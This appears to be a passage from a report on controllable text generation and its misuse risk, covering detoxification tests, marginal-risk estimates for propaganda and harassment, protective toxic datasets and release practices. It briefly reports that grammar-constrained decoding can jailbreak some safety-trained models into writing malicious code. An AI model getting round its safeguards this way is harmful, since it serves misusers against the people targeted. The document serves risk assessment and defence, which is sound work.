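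Recent papers use several substitutes. Eshraghi and colleagues scored their texts with an open classifier based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, while other researchers use Detoxify or train their own. Open classifiers have the advantage that anyone can keep a copy and run the same version years later, but they can still be biased, as Eshraghi and colleagues acknowledge.

### What would settle the question

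None of these detoxification experiments applied a written rule to a current chat assistant. The word lists were tested on GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B, and Saglam and Kalogerias chose models without safety training because they produce toxic text more readily. The 2025 tests of AgentSpec and RoboGuard are closer to current products, but they concern the actions of software agents and robots, not conversation.

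The results may not carry over to chat assistants. An assistant trained to be polite rarely swears, so a word list would have little to remove. Its remaining harmful replies might be courteous and contain no listed words, such as dangerous medical advice or encouragement of a user's delusions. But a rule might help more when users try to provoke the assistant into abandoning its training, since a hard constraint applies to every output regardless of the prompt.

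As a simple first test, developers could collect several hundred replies that people have judged harmful and count how many break the proposed rule. If only 30% do, rejecting replies that break the rule can't remove more than 30% of the harmful ones. Training with the rule might achieve more, as it did with GPT-2, because the model can learn to avoid similar text that the rule doesn't cover.

A full test would compare four versions of the same current assistant: one without an added constraint, one with an exact ban on a word list, one with a verifier and a threshold, and one trained with the rule. All four would receive the same ordinary questions and attempts to provoke harm. People who didn't know which version wrote each reply would judge it in the context of the conversation. The judges should include speakers of the affected dialects and members of the groups that abusive text often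 targets. The researchers should publish the judges' disagreements as well as their average ratings.

The researchers would need to report the share of all replies that were harmful, not just the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful reply over many attempts. They would also need to report how often each version withheld or spoiled a harmless answer, with separate figures for each dialect and group. Because harmful replies from a current assistant may be rare, the test would have to be large. They would need about 4,700 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% at the usual significance level.

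## How much does controllable generation add to the risk of misuse?

Controllable generation adds to the risk of misuse only if it lets people do more harm than they could without it. Someone who wants to harass a colleague can already write the abuse himself, or download a version of an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) that others have stripped of its safety training. SConE and the diffusion-steering experiment showed that control methods can also produce toxic text, but he could get such text before either method existed.

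### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) calls this extra harm the marginal risk and measures it against a reference point, such as existing technology or closed models. For a control method,

marginal risk = expected harm with the method − expected harm without it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes three ways AI can help an attacker. It can make each attack more likely to succeed, increase the number of attacks, or bring larger and better-defended victims within reach. Expected harm is then roughly

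number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm from each success.

The baseline in that paper is an attacker who uses little or no AI. This is suitable for measuring how much risk AI adds overall, but it would exaggerate the effect of a control method, because anyone who can run SConE can also prompt the model it controls.

A more effective method doesn't always increase harm. Suppose 60 of every 100 messages the harasser generates with an ordinary prompt are usable, and a control method raises that to 95, an increase of 58%. If the social network closes his account after 50 messages, he sends 50 with either method, and the marginal risk is zero.

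The 2024 paper recommends that analysts identify the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences before looking for evidence of marginal risk. They should then consider how easily defenders could respond, and state their assumptions. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies it examined were incomplete by this standard. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools. One exception is *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), in which OpenAI compared the malicious capabilities of its open-weight model gpt-oss with those of models that people could already use, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2.

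### Why the added risk may be small

Suppose a group runs fake social media accounts to change people's minds about a political issue. It has a few programmers and runs an open-weight model on its own computers.

The group can already produce persuasive propaganda. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists an experiment with 8,221 people in which AI-written propaganda raised agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for real covert propaganda. Since the AI text was no more persuasive, its main advantage would be its low cost. The group also doesn't need to disable a model's safeguards itself, because people have already fine-tuned numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

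Platforms can close a network of fake accounts regardless of how its operators wrote the posts. Distributing posts also often costs more than writing them. If writing makes up 10% of a campaign's cost, making it free would let the operators run only about 11% more campaigns on the same budget.

A control method might still make each post more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a verifier for this purpose. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK took part in conversations about political issues, most with a model instructed to persuade them. As the verifier, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. They used it for best-of-n, the method SConE was compared with. At each turn, the language model wrote at least 12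 replies, and the program sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on opinion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Added the reward model to Llama 3.1 8B | from about 6 to about 9 |
| Added the reward model to open Llama models, average | 2.3 more |
| Added the reward model to commercial models, average | 0.6 more |
| Told the model to use facts and evidence, average | 2.3 more than a basic prompt |

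The averages cover different sets of models, so they are only roughly comparable. But a short instruction had about as much effect as the reward model had on the open models, and it needed no training data. Fine-tuning the open models on 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment brought no significant gain.

The commercial models, which included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, are now more than a year old. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the reward model helped the commercial models less because their replies were more consistent, so there was less variation to choose from. If so, this kind of control may also add little to newer models with similar training.

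The added risk depends on what the system is compared with. Llama 3.1 8B with the reward model moved opinions about 9 points more than no persuasive conversation did, and about 3 points more than the same model without it. It had little or no advantage over the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a larger commercial model. A propagandist who could already use GPT-4o would therefore have gained little persuasive power from it.

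These results only partly apply to a real campaign. The participants were paid to take part and talked with the model for nine minutes on average, whereas social media users can scroll past a post. The group can also change its tactics as platforms adapt their defences.

### What developers of control methods argue

Some researchers who build control methods also argue that their own work adds little risk. Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022), in *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, steered GPT-2 with two sample passages, one polite and one abusive. Their method favours words to which the model assigns a higher probability after the polite passage than after the abusive one. They acknowledge that the method "can be trivially applied to increase toxicity", but see "little additional risk" because it doesn't go far beyond existing control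 methods.

Their experiments are also somewhat reassuring, because the method had less effect on larger versions of GPT-2. However, they measured only how well the method reduced toxicity, and even the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters.

Comparing a new method only with existing ones can also hide cumulative harm. If ten successive methods each increase harm by 7%, each increase looks minor, but together they nearly double the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect with successive releases of open-weight models. Analysts should therefore also compare a new method with what misusers could do several years earlier.

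Saglam and Kalogerias accept that someone could reverse their detoxification method to produce highly toxic text, but they see no "meaningful malicious utility" in doing so with models that merely continue a passage. This is plausible for the models they tested, since a harasser gains little from a program that finishes his sentences with random abuse. But they also describe the method as fully model-agnostic, so someone might adapt it to a model that follows instructions well, and their argument may not hold there.

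### Where finer control could matter more

Control is more valuable when the wanted property is rare. If a share p of drafts has the property, a user needs 1/p drafts on average to get one. In the diffusion-steering experiment, steering cut this average from about 333 drafts to fewer than two. At a dollar per 1,000 drafts, that saves only about 33 cents per text, minus the cost of the extra computing that steering requires. But if only one draft in ten million had the property, ordinary sampling would cost $10,000 per text, and steering might make such texts affordable.

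Both sampling and steering need a verifier that recognises the target property. Anyone can download a toxicity classifier, but Hackenburg and colleagues needed tens of thousands of conversations to train a model that predicts persuasion. For some harmful aims, a good verifier may be harder to obtain than a control method.

A property can also be rare because every part of the output has to be exactly right. Suppose a misuser needs a file with 200 entries in a strict format, and a model gets each entry right 95% of the time, independently of the others. Only about one file in 28,500 would be completely correct. A hard constraint on the format would make every file valid at the first attempt. However, a program could also check each entry and have the model redo the bad ones, in which case the model would generate about 211 entries in total. The constraint saves many more attempts when the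 entries depend on each other and a program can't check them separately.

Large campaigns need reliable output because nobody reads every post before it goes out. If 2% of a million posts contradict the campaign's message, 20,000 posts could expose the accounts as fake. Cutting the rate to 0.1% would leave 1,000. A filter can also remove some of these posts, so controllable generation adds to the risk only to the extent that it prevents errors a filter couldn't catch as easily.

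Control can also help someone misusing a model avoid oversight. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that small open models can run on a laptop. If a reward model makes one as persuasive as a hosted commercial model, a propagandist can switch to it from a service that might notice the campaign and close the account. The campaign might then last longer, though its posts would be no more persuasive.

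Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, found that output constraints can weaken the safeguards of some safety-trained models. People who argue that control adds little to the risk of misuse often assume that the misuser already has a model without safeguards, so their argument doesn't account for this effect.

### Reports of actual misuse

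The available reports fit the low-risk view better for propaganda than for other kinds of harm. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 described real-world use of AI to influence people as documented but not yet widespread. AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little evidence that people shared the content widely. Only about 1% of social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated.

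The 1% figure is probably incomplete, because detectors often miss AI-generated content and a post counts only if someone has flagged it as misleading.

In cybersecurity, the report finds strong evidence that criminal groups and state-sponsored attackers actively use AI, but it remains uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. By contrast, the 2024 paper on open models reported no evidence that malicious users had successfully used such models to automate the search for software vulnerabilities, and it rated that marginal risk as low. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore become outdated within a couple of years.

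The clearest harm described in the 2024 paper comes from sexual images of people who haven't consented. People could already make such images with Photoshop, but open image models made it much easier for those without editing skills. Users can fine-tune these models to depict a particular person and then share the result. The paper cites several real incidents that clearly harmed the victims. Finer control greatly increased the marginal risk in this case because the harm depends on depicting a particular person. That control came from fine-tuning, though, not from a logical rule.

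The 2026 report's section on influence and manipulation doesn't link any real-world case to logical constraints or verifier-guided decoding. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used them. An insult looks the same whether its author used a prompt, a word rule or SConE, so investigators usually can't identify the method from the text. A company can examine activity on its own service but not what people run privately. Victims also may not report the abuse.

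*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models as evidence that they are safe. The warning applies most strongly to rare and severe harms, which may not happen for years even if the risk is substantial. For common and visible harms, the absence of reports is more informative. If control methods had made online propaganda far more effective, investigators would probably have noticed, even without knowing the cause.

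To estimate how often misuse involves a logical constraint or a verifier, investigators would need a random sample of misuse cases in which they know how the person generated the text. If none of 100 such cases involved either, they could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 3%.

### Harmful text made for protection

Any estimate of harm has to be weighed against the protective uses of the same control. In *ToxiGen* (2022), Thomas Hartvigsen and others used GPT-3 to create about 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. Much of the toxic text demeans a group without slurs or swearwords, so a word list would miss it. For part of the dataset, they used a toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3 towards text that the classifier would misjudge. Training a detector on the statements improved its performance on text written by people. The harmless statements can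 also help correct detectors' known tendency to flag mentions of minority groups as toxic.

Abuse within a relationship is harder to represent in single sentences, because a message such as "send me your location" may be harmless once but threatening as part of a pattern. Real conversations of this kind are private and often legally restricted, so *ConVAWG* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents 6,171 fictional conversations about violence against women and girls. They cover 200 scenarios based on official crime definitions, national statistics and published reviews of domestic homicides. GPT-5.2 wrote the conversations, and activation steering then made selected messages from the abuser more toxic as the situation escalated.

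In a test, the steering raised the average toxicity score from 0.038 to 0.144 but hardly changed the overall quality scores from three AI judges. The steering therefore mainly affected the explicit wording. Much of what makes such a conversation abusive, including surveillance and constant demands, was already in the script.

The full system was also only modestly better than prompting GPT-5.2 to write the conversations. Four AI judges gave the system an average of 4.75 out of 5 and the prompted model 4.68. Human annotators rated a smaller set and saw a larger difference, 4.62 to 4.28. A misuser with the same commercial model might gain as little from control as this protective project did, although a misuser may care more about explicit abuse than about realism.

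The benefits for detection are still modest. A detector trained on the fictional conversations and then on 500 real examples performed about as well on real data as one trained on the real examples alone, though it was much better at recognising the fictional conversations. Models trained to predict escalation in the fictional conversations only weakly predicted which real online discussions would turn into personal attacks. Their best score was 0.643, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

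### Who can limit misuse

A company that hosts a model can inspect the constraints its users submit, such as a schema, a grammar or a list of required words. It can refuse to apply constraints that appear to have a harmful purpose. It can also store each constraint with the prompt and the output, which would help an auditor reconstruct what happened.

A constraint's purpose is often unclear from the constraint alone. A schema with fields for a name and a message could be used for party invitations or threats, so the company also has to check the request and the finished text. Logging also reduces users' privacy, because a record that helps catch a harasser also contains many other users' confidential messages.

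The company can't inspect a verifier that a customer runs elsewhere. Hackenburg and colleagues used their reward model to choose among several replies from closed commercial models, which doesn't require access to the models' internals. To the company, this would look like a customer repeatedly asking for a dozen answers to the same message, which many legitimate customers also do.

With open weights, nobody can log the constraints that people apply on their own computers. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model after release. Hosting sites can delete versions made for harmful purposes, which deters casual misusers but not someone who has already saved a copy.

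Developers have more influence before release. According to the International AI Safety Report, removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times more effective at preventing harmful fine-tuning than defences added after training. Removing these examples also limits what control methods can do, because those methods make some of a model's possible outputs more likely and can't easily supply specialised knowledge that the model lacks. Filtering the data probably helps much less against insults, which don't require such knowledge.

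Restricting open weights would also remove benefits, such as letting outside researchers test a model and letting people keep sensitive data on their own machines. It is unclear how much harm the restriction would prevent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the added risk of open-weight models, compared with closed ones, as an unresolved question.

### What broader-impact statements achieve

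Researchers can also limit misuse through what they publish. In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. The conference replaced the requirement with a checklist in 2021.

In *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Priyanka Nanayakkara and others analysed which consequences researchers discussed in a sample of the 2020 statements, how specific and certain the statements were, and what remedies they recommended. In *AI Ethics Statements* (2022), Carolyn Ashurst and others collected the statements from all the 2020 papers and concluded that a requirement to write them needs the right incentives, clear guidance and constructive discussion. Neither study measured whether the statements prevented misuse, which would require comparing similar papers with and without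 them.

A statement can at least prompt researchers to think about what to release, but researchers who recognise the same danger have made different decisions. Wingate and colleagues left their abusive sample passage out of the paper to avoid printing offensive text, but linked to it in a public code repository so that others could repeat the experiment. This keeps readers from coming across the passage unexpectedly but does little to hinder someone who wants to misuse the method. Saglam and Kalogerias published their code along with a demonstration.

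Lyu and colleagues were more cautious. They plan to release their code, but to share the steering vectors and the prompts that produce toxic text only with researchers who justify their request. Anyone who wants the conversations must sign an agreement that permits only non-commercial research and forbids harassment, profiling real people and training systems meant mainly to produce abuse. The team can withdraw access from anyone who breaks the terms.

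These restrictions make misuse less convenient and give the researchers some control over who receives the data. They offer less protection against experts, because activation steering is a published technique. Withholding the vectors is still reasonable, since most legitimate users want the conversations to train and test detectors and don't need to generate more abuse.

### Comparing the same task with and without control

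An experiment could measure the marginal risk directly by giving people the same task with and without a control method. All participants would have the same open-weight model, budget and number of hours. Some would have experience with language models and others would not, because a method that helps an expert may be too difficult for a beginner.

The researchers would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first could only write prompts. The second could also fine-tune the model and use a classifier to discard poor drafts. The third would have all these tools plus the control method, which would use the same classifier as its verifier. If only the third group had a classifier, the researchers couldn't tell whether any improvement came from the classifier or from the control method.

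The tasks should be harmless substitutes for misuse, such as insulting fictional characters or persuading informed volunteers about a trivial question. Some should require a property that the model often produces, and others one that is very rare or must be exact, where control is most likely to help. People who don't know which group produced each text would judge whether it met the goal. For persuasion, the researchers could measure changes in opinion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did.

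Comparing how many successful texts the second and third groups produce per hour and per dollar would show how much the control method adds to what a misuser can already do. To estimate the added harm, the researchers would also need to know how many of those texts a misuser could deliver.
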